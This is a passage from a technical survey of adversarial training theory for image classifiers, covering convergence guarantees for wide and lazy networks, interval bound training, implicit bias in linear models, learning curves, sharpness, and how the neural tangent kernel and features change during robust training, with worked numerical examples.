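g_W(x) = Σ_r a_r (w_r − w_r(0))·x, summed over the units that are on at the start

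If each weight vector moves by at most R/m^(2/3), a unit can switch only if its starting pre-activation is smaller than that. Typical pre-activations have size 1/√m, so a share of about R/m^(1/6) of the units, or Rm^(5/6) units, can switch. Each changes the output by at most about m^(−1/3) × R/m^(2/3) = R/m. The network therefore differs from its linear version by a total of order R²/m^(1/6), and a covering argument like the one described earlier extends this to all inputs at once.

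The same scaling explains why no projection is needed. One update moves a weight vector by at most η/m^(1/3), so with η of order ε/m^(1/3), all T updates move it by at most about R²/(ε m^(2/3)). Training therefore stops before the weights get far from their initial values. But for the linear approximation to stay accurate despite this movement, the proof requires a width of at least order (R²/ε)²⁴.

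| Theorem | Width | At R = 10, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, deep ReLU, H = 3 | R⁹H¹⁶/ε⁷ | 4 × 10²³ |
| Gao and colleagues, two layers, smooth units | R⁴/ε² | 10⁶ |
| Zhang and colleagues, two layers, ReLU | at least (R²/ε)²⁴ | 10⁷² |

### A step function made from a polynomial

The second half of the proof constructs a robust network. The distance between two unit vectors determines their inner product. An input within ρ of the training example x_i has an inner product with x_i of at least 1 − ρ²/2. An input within ρ of any other example is at least s − ρ away from x_i, so its inner product with x_i is at most 1 − (s − ρ)²/2. The gap between these two bounds is s(s − 2ρ)/2.

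Zhang and colleagues take a polynomial q that is close to 1 above the gap and close to 0 below it, and set

f*(x) = Σ_i y_i q(x_i·x)

Within the perturbation set of x_i, only the i-th term matters, so f* is close to y_i. A polynomial that rises steeply inside a narrow gap needs a high degree, here up to (24/γ) ln(48n/ε). A high-degree polynomial can have large coefficients, in which case the weights must move further before a linearised network can reproduce f*, and this is why 1/γ appears in the exponent.

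With s = 0.3 and ρ = 0.05, the inner products are at least 0.99875 with the right example and at most 0.96875 with any other. Then γ = 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and the exponent 1/γ is about 17. The table compares this case with randomly drawn inputs, which are about √1.5 apart in high dimension, and with examples that are closer together. It uses ρ = 0.05, n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1.

| Smallest distance s | γ | 1/γ | (n/ε)^(1/γ) |
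|---|---|---|---|
| 1.22 (random inputs) | 1.38 | 0.73 | 800 |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 17 | 5 × 10⁶⁶ |
| 0.15 | 0.0075 | 133 | 10⁵³³ |

The theorem's width is a large polynomial in the quantity in the last column. The proof bounds the coefficients of q, a polynomial of degree D, by roughly 2^(6D), or (48n/ε)^(100/γ). Even for random inputs, this bound is above 10⁴⁰⁰. Neither this theorem nor that of Gao and colleagues gives a width that anyone could build, so the advance is in how the width scales with d.

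Zhang and colleagues measured the distance from each of 500 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 training images to the nearest other image in the training set, and concluded that probably only a very small fraction of images are too close to another. One can drop those images and count them as errors. They also point out that the bound is flawed because the required width stays exponential as ρ goes to zero, when it should fall to what ordinary training needs, which is polynomial in 1/γ.

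### What low surrogate loss means

The guarantee covers only the best step of the run, the training examples, and the attack used in training. The restriction to the best step is mild because the proofs bound the average surrogate loss over all steps. At least half of the steps therefore have a surrogate loss of at most twice that average, and one can measure this loss during training to choose a good step.

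The restriction to the attack used in training matters much more. An attack that leaves every input unchanged satisfies all the assumptions, and the theorem then describes ordinary training. The theorems also allow outcomes such as catastrophic overfitting, where a network is accurate under FGSM but not under PGD. If the attack always finds the worst input within ρ, the surrogate loss equals the robust loss and the guarantee covers every attack within ρ, but no theorem here shows that PGD always finds that input.

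### Why lazy networks can be both robust and vulnerable

The theorem of Wang and colleagues on lazy training seems to contradict these results. It shows that one gradient step on the input, with length of order 1/√d, flips the prediction of every network whose units have each moved by at most R/√m from their starting weights. Wang and colleagues suggest that the robust network assumed by Gao and colleagues may not exist, and say that differences in the starting weights may not matter. They add that Gao and colleagues bound only the error on training examples. This limit on the bound does not resolve the apparent contradiction, because the training inputs are also fixed before the weights are drawn, so the attack works on each of them with high probability.

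The answer depends on the differences at initialization, because the attack follows the large random input gradient that the initial weights create.

| | Input gradient at the start | Movement allowed per unit, if starting weights have entries of size 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | √(d/2) | R/√m, with R fixed as d grows |
| Gao and colleagues, two layers | 0 | about R/√m, with R set by the data and the attack |
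| Zhang and colleagues | √(d/2)/m^(1/3) | R/m^(1/6), with R set by n, ε and γ |

In the network of Zhang and colleagues, small output weights shrink the initial random function, and the hidden weights may move m^(1/3) times as far as in the vulnerability theorem. At d = 3,072, the initial gradient in the setting of Wang and colleagues has length 39, so an attack with ρ = 0.05 shifts the output by about 2. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues requires a width of at least order d³. At m = d³, the initial gradient has length 0.013, and the same attack shifts the initial output by less than 0.001. By the earlier estimate, robustness requires R to be at least about ρ√(2d), which is 4 here. This does not rule out robustness in the network of Zhang and colleagues, because the movement allowed there corresponds to a radius of R m^(1/3) in the units of Wang and colleagues, more than 3,000 times R.

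In the two-layer network of Gao and colleagues, the paired units cancel the random gradient, and the function consists only of what training adds. For the smooth unit ln(1 + eᵘ), an attack of length ρ changes the weight gradient by at most 1.5ρ when m ≥ d, so it changes the output of a wide lazy network by at most about 1.5ρR, where R is the total distance the weights move in training. If the n training inputs are orthogonal and the labels are ±1, fitting them requires R ≈ 1.85√n, and the network then withstands every attack on them shorter than about 0.36/√n. With 100 examples that is 0.036, twice 1/√d at d = 3,072. Lazy training thus permits some robustness, which shrinks as the number of examples grows.

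The conflict may be real for the deep theorem, because its starting network has a random input gradient of order √d that nothing cancels. The theorem of Wang and colleagues covers only one hidden layer, but the same scaling suggests that no network in the region is robust when R is fixed and d is large. The deep convergence theorem would still be true, since training would match a W* with a high robust loss.

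Data separation explains another apparent conflict. Hou and colleagues prove that in the kernel regime, fitting noisy examples exactly makes the worst-case error diverge if nρ^d tends to infinity. Under this condition, each perturbation set comes to contain many other training examples. Zhang and colleagues instead assume s > 2ρ, so no two perturbation sets overlap.

### Outside the lazy regime

Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, drop the requirement that the network be wide. Their network has one hidden layer of leaky ReLUs, max(αu, u) with 0 < α ≤ 1, and output weights fixed at ±κ. It can have any width and any bounded starting weights. However, they make the strong assumption that some linear classifier with a unit weight vector separates the classes with a margin M larger than ρ. A linear model would therefore be enough for such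 data, as they acknowledge, but no one had proved that adversarial training of a nonlinear network succeeds even in this case.

Each update uses a fresh example, so the result concerns new inputs as well. Take inputs of length at most 1 and small starting weights. Then, after at most about

4(1 + ρ)² / ((M − ρ)² α² ε²)

updates, some step has an expected error of at most 2ε on new inputs under the attack used in training, whatever that attack is. With M = 0.2, ρ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, this is about 78,000 updates for α = 1 and 7.8 million for α = 0.1.

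To reach beyond the training attack, Mianjy and Arora change the loss that PGD maximises. The usual loss, ln(1 + exp(−margin)), is nearly flat where the network is confidently right. They use its reflection, −ln(1 + exp(margin)), which ranks attacks on a two-class example in the same order but is steep there. At a margin of 6, the slope rises in size from 0.0025 to 0.9975, so PGD with plain gradient steps no longer stalls. They then prove that PGD finds an attack nearly as damaging as the best one, provided that some attack is β-effective: it drives the margin, computed with the hidden weights scaled to total norm 1, down to −β or lower. The theorem requires

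β ≥ 2ρ(1 − α)κ√m

and bounds the share of new examples with such an attack by 2ε.

The condition on β limits which attacks the bound covers. With the hidden weights at norm 1, a change of length ρ in the input changes the output by at most ρκ√m. For α ≤ 1/2, the smallest permitted β is at least that large, so no attack can push a correctly classified example below −β, and the bound applies only to examples that the network misclassifies without any attack. Mianjy and Arora note that a smaller κ makes β as small as desired, but it shrinks all outputs by the same factor and changes no prediction. The guarantee against stronger attacks therefore covers attacks on correctly classified examples only for α above 1/2, and it covers every successful attack only at α = 1, where the network is linear.

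Later convergence proofs cover other architectures. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) considers data made of a signal vector μ and noise, with attacks of length up to ρ. It proves that the training loss falls to ε after a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηε(‖μ‖ + ρ)²). The internal vectors that determine the weight of each image patch must have a dimension of at least order n²/ε², times a power of the signal-to-noise ratio. The proof also requires ρ to be smaller than ‖μ‖ by a constant factor, because the output on the signal grows at a rate set by (‖μ‖ − ρ)².

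### Training on interval bounds

Training can also lower an upper bound on the robust loss instead of the loss at attacked inputs. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes the range of every unit, as described earlier for units that cannot switch. Under the maximum norm, the pre-activation w·x can change by at most ρ‖w‖₁. IBP bounds the margin from below by simultaneously setting every unit that raises the margin to its lowest value and every unit that lowers it to its highest. If this bound is positive, no attack within ρ can change the prediction.

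Usually no single input produces all these extremes, so the bound is pessimistic. For the two-unit network at x = (1, 0.4) and ρ = 0.06, one unit can fall to 0.48 and the other can rise to 1.52, so the bound is 3 × 0.48 − 1.52 = −0.08. The true worst output is 0.4 − 6 × 0.06 = 0.04, so the network is robust at this input, but IBP cannot certify it.

The repeated-game argument does not cover this method, because the bound need not correspond to any attacked input. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) instead adapts the kernel analysis of ordinary training to a ReLU network with one wide hidden layer, logistic loss and gradient flow. The proof assumes that input coordinates lie between the perturbation radius ρ and 1, and that no two training examples become parallel under any allowed perturbation. Its kernel compares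 the gradients of the lower bounds on the margins. If the kernel's smallest eigenvalue λ₀ is positive, ρ is small enough and the network is wide enough, then with probability at least 1 − p, training certifies every training example against all attacks within ρ.

The limit on ρ is extremely tight. One part of it is that ρ must be at most of order

p²λ₀² / (d^2.5 n⁴)

(The theorem states n³, but the inequality in its proof gives n⁴.) For 100 MNIST images, with p = 0.1 and λ₀ and the constants set to 1, this is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸.

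Unlike in the theorems on attacked inputs, increasing the width does not remove this limit, as the loss at the start of training shows. At width 10,000, d = 784 and ρ = 0.01, the range of a typical unit extends about 6.3 in each direction. The certified margin assumes the worst value in every unit's range at once, so the effects add up over the units and lower the margin by about 313. An actual attack of this size lowers the margin of the random network by only about 4. Doubling the width multiplies the 313 by √2. The length of time a network can train before its kernel changes too much also grows only like √m, so the two effects cancel and only a smaller ρ helps.

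In experiments on the MNIST digits 2 and 5, Wang, Shi and colleagues held ρ at 0.04 throughout training. The certified training error stayed far from zero even at width 80,000, and at larger ρ it rose to nearly 50%, the level of random guessing. This result agrees with the prediction that width alone cannot make the method work, but it does not test the theorem's formula, because these radii are vastly larger than the theorem allows. In practice, IBP training usually starts at ρ = 0 and raises the radius gradually, which the theorem does not cover.

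## Adversarial training of linear models: direction, speed and step size

The convergence theorems for wide networks bound the loss but do not identify the weights that training reaches. For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x, one can track the weights during training, because the worst attack of maximum norm ρ lowers every margin by exactly ρ‖w‖₁. The robust loss is then an explicit convex function of w, although its gradient jumps when a weight changes sign.

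### The robust maximum-margin direction

Suppose some linear classifier gets every training example right under every attack within ρ. As in ordinary training, the weights then grow without limit, and the question is which direction they approach. The robust maximum-margin direction u is the unit vector that makes the smallest margin after the attack as large as possible:

γ = max over ‖u‖₂ = 1 of min_i (y_i x_i·u − ρ‖u‖₁)

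For a single training example, we get u by shrinking each coordinate of the example toward zero by ρ, setting coordinates of size ρ or less to zero, and rescaling the result to length 1. Those small coordinates get no weight because the attack can erase them.

Feng and Paudice's two points from the first section, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both have label +1, and ρ is 1/4. If w has no negative entries, their margins after the attack are w₁/4 and (w₁ + w₂)/4. The smaller is w₁/4, so u = (1, 0) and γ = 1/4. Without an attack, the smaller margin is w₁/2 + w₂/4, which is largest in the direction (2, 1)/√5. Ordinary training tends to this direction, where the smallest margin after the attack is 0.224 instead of 0.25.

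### The first theorem and its tiny steps

Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that adversarial training of a linear classifier converges to the robust maximum-margin direction. They used the exponential loss and computed the worst attack exactly at every step.

Under Euclidean attacks, the weights w converge to the same direction as in ordinary training, because the attack subtracts the same amount, ρ, from the margins of every unit vector. The length of w grows faster, roughly like ln t/(γ₂ − ρ), where γ₂ is the largest ordinary margin, while the part of w perpendicular to the limiting direction stays bounded. At ρ = 0.95γ₂, the radius in one of the paper's experiments, the weights grow about 20 times as fast as in ordinary training. At any fixed radius, the speed-up is a constant factor. The theorem's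 much larger speed-up, from an error of order 1/ln T to one of order ln T/√T after T steps, requires ρ to approach γ₂ as T increases.

Under the maximum norm, the limit is u, but the proof requires extremely small steps. Feng and Paudice summarise the condition as a step size that shrinks exponentially with √d. In a two-dimensional experiment, Li and colleagues approximated the maximum norm by a norm based on the 1,000th powers of the coordinates. Their formula would allow a step of about 10⁻¹⁴⁸ in this experiment, but the direction still converged with a step of 0.1.

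### The same limit for any constant step

Feng and Paudice later removed the condition on the step size. They assume only that the data are separable under attack, and use the logistic loss with exact attacks and full gradient descent. Write the weights after t steps as v u + r, where r is perpendicular to u. For any constant step size η, starting from zero,

v ≥ (1/γ) ln(1 + ηγ²t/2) and ‖r‖ ≤ C ln ln t

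where C depends on the data, ρ and η but not on t. The distance between w/‖w‖ and u is at most 2‖r‖/v, which is of order ln ln t / ln t. The earlier theorem gave 1/√(ln t).

At every step, at least one example has a margin of at most γv after the attack, so the loss there has a slope of at least e^(−γv)/2. Every attacked example pushes the weights along u by at least γ times its slope. So v grows by at least (ηγ/2)e^(−γv) per step, and adding up these increases shows that v grows at least logarithmically with the number of steps.

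Feng and Paudice bound r by comparing the weights with a reference point, similar to the comparison with a robust network in the proofs for wide networks. This comparison needs only convexity, so it works even where the gradient jumps. Large steps also cause no lasting problem, because the updates shrink as the loss falls and the sum of their squared lengths stays finite.

The two-point example shows that the rate is tight. After the first step both weights stay positive, and the updates are

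w₁ ← w₁ + (η/4)(s₁ + s₂) and w₂ ← w₂ + (η/4)s₂

with s₁ = 1/(1 + e^(w₁/4)) and s₂ = 1/(1 + e^((w₁+w₂)/4)). The attack erases the second coordinate of (1/2, 1/4), so only the other point increases w₂, and its push weakens as w₂ grows. As a result, w₁ grows like 4 ln t and w₂ like 4 ln ln t. We estimated the path for η = 1 from these equations:

| Steps | w₂/w₁ | Smallest margin after the attack, as a share of the best |
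|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 95% |
| 1 million | 0.21 | 98% |
| 10¹² | 0.13 | 99% |

As in the two-neuron network trained without attacks, slow convergence costs little robustness here.

### A rate on each data set, but none across data sets

The theorem on direction also implies that the robust loss falls like 1/t, up to logarithmic factors, on every separable data set. In ordinary logistic regression, the loss can fall faster. Wu and colleagues proved in 2024 that with large steps the loss can oscillate at first but eventually falls steadily. With a step size proportional to the planned number of steps T, the loss reaches order 1/T², up to logarithmic factors.

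Feng and Paudice prove that neither property carries over to adversarial training. For every radius ρ below 2 and every T above 64/ρ, they construct a data set on which, whatever the step size, the robust loss after T steps exceeds a positive constant that depends only on ρ. If training continues, the loss on this data set also rises infinitely often.

The data set is a single example with one large coordinate, 2, and 16T⁴ small ones of size 1/(4T²). The robust direction puts no weight on the small coordinates because they are below ρ. But the first update starts from w = 0, where an attack has no effect, so the update gives each small coordinate a small positive weight. The next attack reverses the sign of those coordinates, and the update pushes their weights past zero. After that, the small weights oscillate, and the attack exploits all of them at once.

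Take ρ = 1 and T = 100, which requires 1.6 billion coordinates. After 100 steps, the large coordinate has added at most 400η to the margin, while the small ones have subtracted at least 5,000η when the step size is large. The proof then gives two cases:

- If η is above about 0.007, the loss is still above 17.
- If η is smaller, the weights have moved so little that the margin is at most 2.8 and the loss at least 0.06.

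At T = 1,000, the same calculation gives a loss of at least 0.52 for every step size, compared with 0.69 at the start.

This is consistent with the 1/t rate, because the rate's constant depends on the data set and the step size. The curves min(1, k/t) behave the same way. Each falls like 1/t once t exceeds k, yet at any time T the curve with k = T is still at 1. The loss on the data set built for T = 100 tends to zero as training continues, but no single bound covers the data sets for every T.

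The loss can rise infinitely often even in two dimensions. The same argument works for the single example x = (1, 0.5) with label +1 and ρ = 0.8. Let s be the slope of the loss. Each step adds 0.2ηs to w₁. It lowers w₂ by 0.3ηs when w₂ is positive and raises it by 1.3ηs when w₂ is negative, so w₂ keeps crossing zero. When w₂ is positive, the margin after the attack is 0.2w₁ − 0.3w₂. If w₂ drops below zero and returns on the next step, w₁ gains about 0.4ηs and w₂ about 1.0ηs over the two steps. The margin then changes by about 0.08ηs − 0.30ηs = −0.22ηs, so the loss is higher than it was two steps earlier. These rises shrink along with s, which is why the loss can still converge to zero.

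### When each round retrains from scratch

Adversarial training can fail even for linear classifiers if each round trains the classifier to optimality against the latest attack. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies this procedure as a game in which the attacker and the classifier alternately play their best responses. The classifier minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), plus a penalty on the squared weights. Given the label y, the input coordinates are independent and coordinate j has mean yμ_j. A coordinate is non-robust if |μ_j| ≤ ρ, because an attack can then move its mean to zero or beyond.

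If a non-robust coordinate has positive weight, the attack shifts its mean to the wrong side of zero, and the retrained classifier gives it a negative or zero weight. The next attack pushes the coordinate the other way. We can see this with inputs yx, where x has one coordinate of 1 and fifty coordinates of 0.1, and ρ = 0.2. Because the classes are symmetric, the best response to any attack points along the attacked version of x.

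| Weights, up to scale | Margin before the attack | Margin after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, then fifty times −0.1 | 0.30 | −0.86 |
| 0.8, then fifty times 0.3 | 2.30 | −0.86 |
| 0.8, then fifty times 0 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Retraining alternates forever between the classifiers in the top two rows. Both classify every original input correctly and every attacked input incorrectly, even though the classifier in the last row is robust. Balcan and colleagues also found perfect clean accuracy with zero robust accuracy in an experiment on synthetic data.

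Their general theorem states that the weights do not converge if there are enough non-robust coordinates, the penalty is large enough, and ρ exceeds 2μ_j for each of these coordinates. The guaranteed oscillation can be small. For example, with ρ = 0.2, a penalty coefficient of 10, and 100,000 coordinates of mean 0.05 and standard deviation 1, the theorem guarantees only that at least 0.01% of the squared weight stays on non-robust coordinates.

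Balcan and colleagues prove that minimising the closed-form robust loss directly, with the same hinge loss and penalty, gives every non-robust coordinate zero weight, so the loss function does not cause the problem. The game also has an equilibrium in which the learner uses this classifier and the attacker moves the mean of each non-robust coordinate to exactly zero.

This failure, unlike the positive results, depends on optimising fully against one fixed attack in each round. Gradient descent takes a single step per round and adds it to all earlier steps, which full retraining discards. In the example, an attacked non-robust coordinate is −0.1 when its weight is positive and 0.3 when its weight is negative. The first case occurs about three times as often during gradient descent, so the contributions nearly cancel and the direction tends to the robust one. Li and colleagues cite a related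 2019 result by Charles and colleagues, in which gradient updates reached a given margin in exponentially fewer rounds than full retraining.

### Exact learning curves for random data

Most practical training uses stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights on a few examples at a time. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, describes its path under Euclidean attacks almost exactly when the dimension d is large. Every step draws a fresh input x from one of two Gaussian clusters with means μ_i and covariance matrices K_i, which must share their eigenvectors. The loss g depends on the input only through w·x. A Euclidean attack can change w·x by any amount up to ρ‖w‖, so the update is

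w ← w − (η/d) g′(w·x + ρσ‖w‖) (x + ρσ w/‖w‖)

where σ, which is +1 or −1 for a convex loss, is the sign that gives the higher loss.

The robust loss on new data depends on w only through a few numbers, such as wᵀK_i w, w·μ_i and ‖w‖². Sabelli derives a system of differential equations for these numbers, with one group of equations for each eigenvector. One unit of time in these equations corresponds to d steps. With probability approaching 1, the actual values differ from the solution by at most a constant times d^(−ε), for any ε below 1/2. This holds over any fixed time interval, as long as the weights stay bounded and away from zero, where the worst attack is not unique.

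A stochastic differential equation gives the same limit:

dw = −η ∇L_rob(w) dt + η √(Σ/d) dB

Here L_rob is the robust loss on new data, B is Brownian motion, and Σ is E[g′²](K_i + μ_iμ_iᵀ) averaged over the clusters. The weights follow the gradient of the robust loss plus random noise. The noise does not vanish as d grows, because it acts in d directions at once.

The clearest predictions concern least squares with a single cluster centred at zero. Let A be the root-mean-square error on clean inputs, so that the ordinary loss is L = A²/2. The worst attack raises the absolute error on each input by ρ‖w‖. Since the errors are Gaussian, their average size is cA with c = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, and

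L_rob = ½(A² + 2cρA‖w‖ + ρ²‖w‖²)

∇L_rob = (1 + cρ‖w‖/A) ∇L + (cρA/‖w‖ + ρ²) w

The gradient is that of ordinary least squares with a changed step size, plus a term that pulls the weights towards zero, as the penalty on squared weights does in ridge regression. The step size and the pull both depend on the ratio ‖w‖/A, which Sabelli identifies as the quantity that governs training. With ρ = 0.5 and ‖w‖ = 1, reducing A from 1 to 0.1 raises the step-size factor from 1.4 to 5.0 and lowers the ratio of the pull to that factor from 0.46 to 0.06. If training converges, the final weights solve an ordinary ridge regression whose penalty comes from a fixed-point equation for ‖w‖/A.

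Sabelli also proves that no constant step size guarantees that the weights move steadily closer to the minimiser of the robust loss. In ordinary least squares without label noise, a small enough constant step does guarantee this, because the updates vanish at the solution. Under attack, every example still has an error of ρ‖w‖ at the solution, so the updates stay large and keep moving the weights.

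The attacks in this theory are small compared with the inputs. When the covariance is the identity matrix, an input has length about √d, so at d = 3,072 an attack with ρ = 1 changes it by 1.8% of its length. The reduction to a few numbers also relies on the Euclidean norm, because under the maximum norm the loss depends on ‖w‖₁, which these numbers do not determine.

### Sharpness in networks

To test whether large steps also act differently in networks, Feng and Paudice measured the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, while holding the attacked inputs fixed. On a quadratic function with curvature κ, each gradient step with step size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηκ, so training diverges once κ exceeds 2/η. In ordinary full-batch training of networks, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and then stays near that value,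 which is called the edge of stability.

They trained four kinds of network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes, using the squared loss and full gradient descent:

| Network | Weights |
|---|---|
| Fully connected, two hidden layers of width 256 | 854,000 |
| Convolutional, two layers | 544,000 |
| Residual, nine blocks | 293,000 |
| Vision transformer, depth four | 661,000 |

The attacks used FGSM with radii of 2/255 to 4/255 in the maximum norm, or 28/255 to 112/255 in the Euclidean norm. In adversarial training the sharpness first rose, as in ordinary training. It then oscillated with a downward trend and fell well below 2/η, which is 400 at the smallest step size, η = 0.005. The pattern was the same with PGD and on house-number photographs from SVHN. When small random changes replaced the attacks on the convolutional network, the sharpness behaved as in ordinary training. Constantly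 changing the training data is therefore not enough to explain the fall.

Their explanation uses a model with two weights, a and b, that predicts b(a + z) from an input z. The only training example has z = 0 and target 0, and the loss is the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to 1 and linear beyond. Without an attack, the loss is zero wherever ab = 0. From a suitable large initialization, training with step size η stops near a = 0 with b still large, where the sharpness is b², just below 2/η. An attack of size ρ leaves an error of at least ρ|b|, so b must also shrink to zero. The final sharpness is then (|a| + ρ)², which Feng and Paudice prove is of order η + ρ² for small enough η. With η = 0.01, ρ = 0.1 and constants set to 1, the sharpness is 0.02, compared with nearly 200 in ordinary training.

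In this model b is also the input gradient, so the attack lowers the sharpness by making the prediction independent of the input. A classification network's predictions must depend on the input, so the model may exaggerate the effect. The gradient of the robust loss can also change abruptly even when the sharpness is low, because the sharpness measurement holds the attacked inputs fixed and so leaves out the jumps that occur when the worst attack changes.

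## Adversarial training when the network learns features

In a linear model or a lazy network, training only reweights features that exist from the start. In practical networks, training also changes the features themselves. The NTK then changes too, because it stays constant only while the weight gradients do.

### How the kernel moves

To measure the change, one computes the kernel matrix for the same images at two times, K₁ and K₂, and takes

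distance = 1 − ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / (‖K₁‖ ‖K₂‖)

which is zero when the two matrices differ only in scale. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, tracked this distance over 200 epochs (passes through the training data). They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and a deeper one for CIFAR-10, with 20-step PGD at ρ = 0.3 and 8/255. The kernel changed quickly at first under both ordinary and adversarial training. Under adversarial training it moved further but settled within a few epochs, while under ordinary training it kept growing and reached a norm orders of magnitude larger.

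Adversarial training also concentrated more of the kernel's norm in its 20 largest eigenvalues. In infinitely wide networks, the leading eigenvectors tend to give the features most robust to FGSM, so Tsilivis and Kempe infer that the trained network relies more on robust features. But reweighting existing features is probably not enough. When Tsilivis and Kempe kept only the most robust features of a fixed kernel, they could not get an accurate and robust classifier for all ten digits.

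In *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022) tested whether the learned kernel itself makes a model robust. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, froze its kernel, and fitted a new linear model on the weight gradients, whose output started at zero. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD at ρ = 4/255.

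| Frozen kernel | New model trained on clean images | New model trained on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 34% / 0% | 10% / 6% |
| After ordinary training | 85% / 41% | 85% / 76% |
| After adversarial training | 80% / 55% | 81% / 58% |

Full adversarial training of the network gave 82% and 52%. A model that uses the kernel from adversarial training therefore gains robustness even when it is trained without attacked images. The initial kernel is nearly useless, so the convergence theorems for lazy training do not describe this kind of network.

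The 76% figure warrants more caution because Loo and colleagues have no clear explanation for it and acknowledge that PGD is unproven against models of this type. Some of the apparent robustness may come from misleading gradients.

The benefit also depends on keeping the kernel frozen. With the kernel fixed at its state from the tenth epoch of adversarial training, the new model reached 62% accuracy under PGD. When ordinary gradient descent was allowed to change the kernel, accuracy fell to about 45%, although the kernel moved by a distance of only 0.01 to 0.03.

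Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs at ρ = 8/255 and found three stages. The kernel changed rapidly for about 10 epochs, stayed almost constant until epoch 100, and changed again when they cut the learning rate tenfold. Loo and colleagues had found that adversarial training spreads the kernel's eigenvalues more evenly than ordinary training does, but in this longer run Li and colleagues found that the difference between PGD and ordinary training disappeared in the third stage.

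The two groups also disagree about the early kernels. Loo and colleagues found that ordinary and adversarial training soon produce different kernels, while Li and colleagues found that the kernels stay nearly the same until the learning rate falls. Both results suggest that ordinary training provides much of what a robust network needs. When Li and colleagues trained on clean images for the first 100 epochs and on attacked images afterwards, the network became about as robust as with attacks throughout, and training took 11,500 seconds instead of 18,000.

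### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) prove in *Feature Purification* that, in their model, ordinary training finds the robust features but adds a small flaw to each, and that adversarial training removes these flaws.

Each input combines a few patterns from a large dictionary:

x = z_1 p_1 + … + z_d p_d + noise

The patterns p_j are orthogonal vectors of length 1. About k of the d coefficients z_j are nonzero, with absolute values between 1/√k and 1. The label is the sign of s·z, where every entry of s has absolute value of order 1. The noise may have a larger norm than the signal.

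Without noise, the linear classifier with weights Σ_j s_j p_j labels every clean input correctly. But its weight vector has length about √d, so an attack of order 1/√d flips most predictions. A network with one pair of ReLU units per pattern and a threshold of about 1/(2√k) can be more robust. To activate the units of an absent pattern, an attacker must change the input by at least the threshold along that pattern. Such a network withstands attacks much shorter than 1/√k.

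Ordinary training comes close to this solution in two steps:

1. At the random start, some units happen to match one pattern slightly better than the others. That match grows fastest, until the pattern dominates the unit's weights.
2. Each unit also picks up a little of every other pattern, and its weights become roughly s_j p_j + (k/d) Σ_i s_i p_i, up to scale.

Allen-Zhu and Li call the second term a dense mixture. It arises because each example pushes the weights of the active units along yx. Up to noise, the component of this push along Σ_i s_i p_i is y(s·z), which is never negative because y is the sign of s·z. The mixture therefore builds up even if a unit starts as a pure pattern. Each unit still keeps one dominant pattern here, whereas ordinary training on clustered data can average whole classes of features.

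A clean input contains few patterns and barely activates the mixture, but an attack can add a little of every pattern at once. The next table shows the estimated effect for d = 1,000,000, k = 500 and ρ = 0.01, with s_j = ±1. The estimates set unknown constants to 1 and ignore what the thresholds subtract. The clean output has a typical size of 1.

| Case | Change in the output |
|---|---|
| Clean input, effect of all mixtures | 0.25 towards the correct class |
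| Attack along the mixture | 2.5 towards the wrong class |
| Same attack after removing the mixtures | 0.005 towards the wrong class |
| Worst attack after removing the mixtures | 0.22 towards the wrong class |

About 500 units are active, and the attack shifts them all in the same direction. This direction depends only on the data, which explains why the same perturbation also fools independently trained networks.

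Adversarial training reverses the direction of the updates that created the mixture. The attacked input's component along Σ_i s_i p_i, times the label, is about 1 − ρ√d = −9 instead of 1, so gradient descent shrinks the mixture and leaves the dominant pattern almost unchanged. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the total squared change in the weights is a vanishing fraction of their squared length.

The guarantee is stronger than those for lazy networks in one respect. Training with the fast gradient method, a one-step attack along the input gradient, makes the network robust to every attack within ρ, even on new inputs. Ordinary training leaves the network vulnerable even with unlimited examples.

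To simplify the analysis, the proof fixes the output weights, gives all units the same threshold, which rises on a set schedule, and starts adversarial training from an ordinarily trained network. The gap between the two kinds of training can also be narrow. For k = d^0.36, the case in the main theorems, the estimates behind the table imply that ordinary training fails at a radius of about √d/k² and that no classifier can be robust beyond about 1/√k. The ratio of these radii is d^0.04, which is only 1.7 at d = 1,000,000, though it grows when more patterns are active.

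In experiments with AlexNet and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training changed most units' weights only moderately. Allen-Zhu and Li report that the cosine between a unit's weights before and after adversarial training is typically 0.8, while the cosine with its random initialization is typically at most 0.2. For ResNet-34, this moderate change raised robust accuracy from 0% to more than 42%, while clean accuracy was above 80% before and above 65% after.

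### Why the lazy regime cannot purify

A lazy network cannot remove the mixtures in this way, because its features are fixed. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a lower bound for the NTK of their two-layer network, under these conditions:

- The width is at most a fixed power of d.
- The data have no noise, and the patterns are the coordinate axes, so a linear classifier separates the clean data.
- The number of active patterns is k = d^c for some small c > 0 (the theorem prints 1/d^c, apparently a misprint).
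- The attack has radius k^(−100) in the maximum norm.

With high probability over the random features, every function in this kernel's space then has a robust error of nearly 50% or more, however it is trained. A learned network can withstand a much larger radius, about k^(−1.76). Intuitively, a robust classifier must respond to large coefficients and ignore small ones, but a kernel of moderate width behaves like a low-degree polynomial, which cannot be flat near zero and then rise quickly enough.

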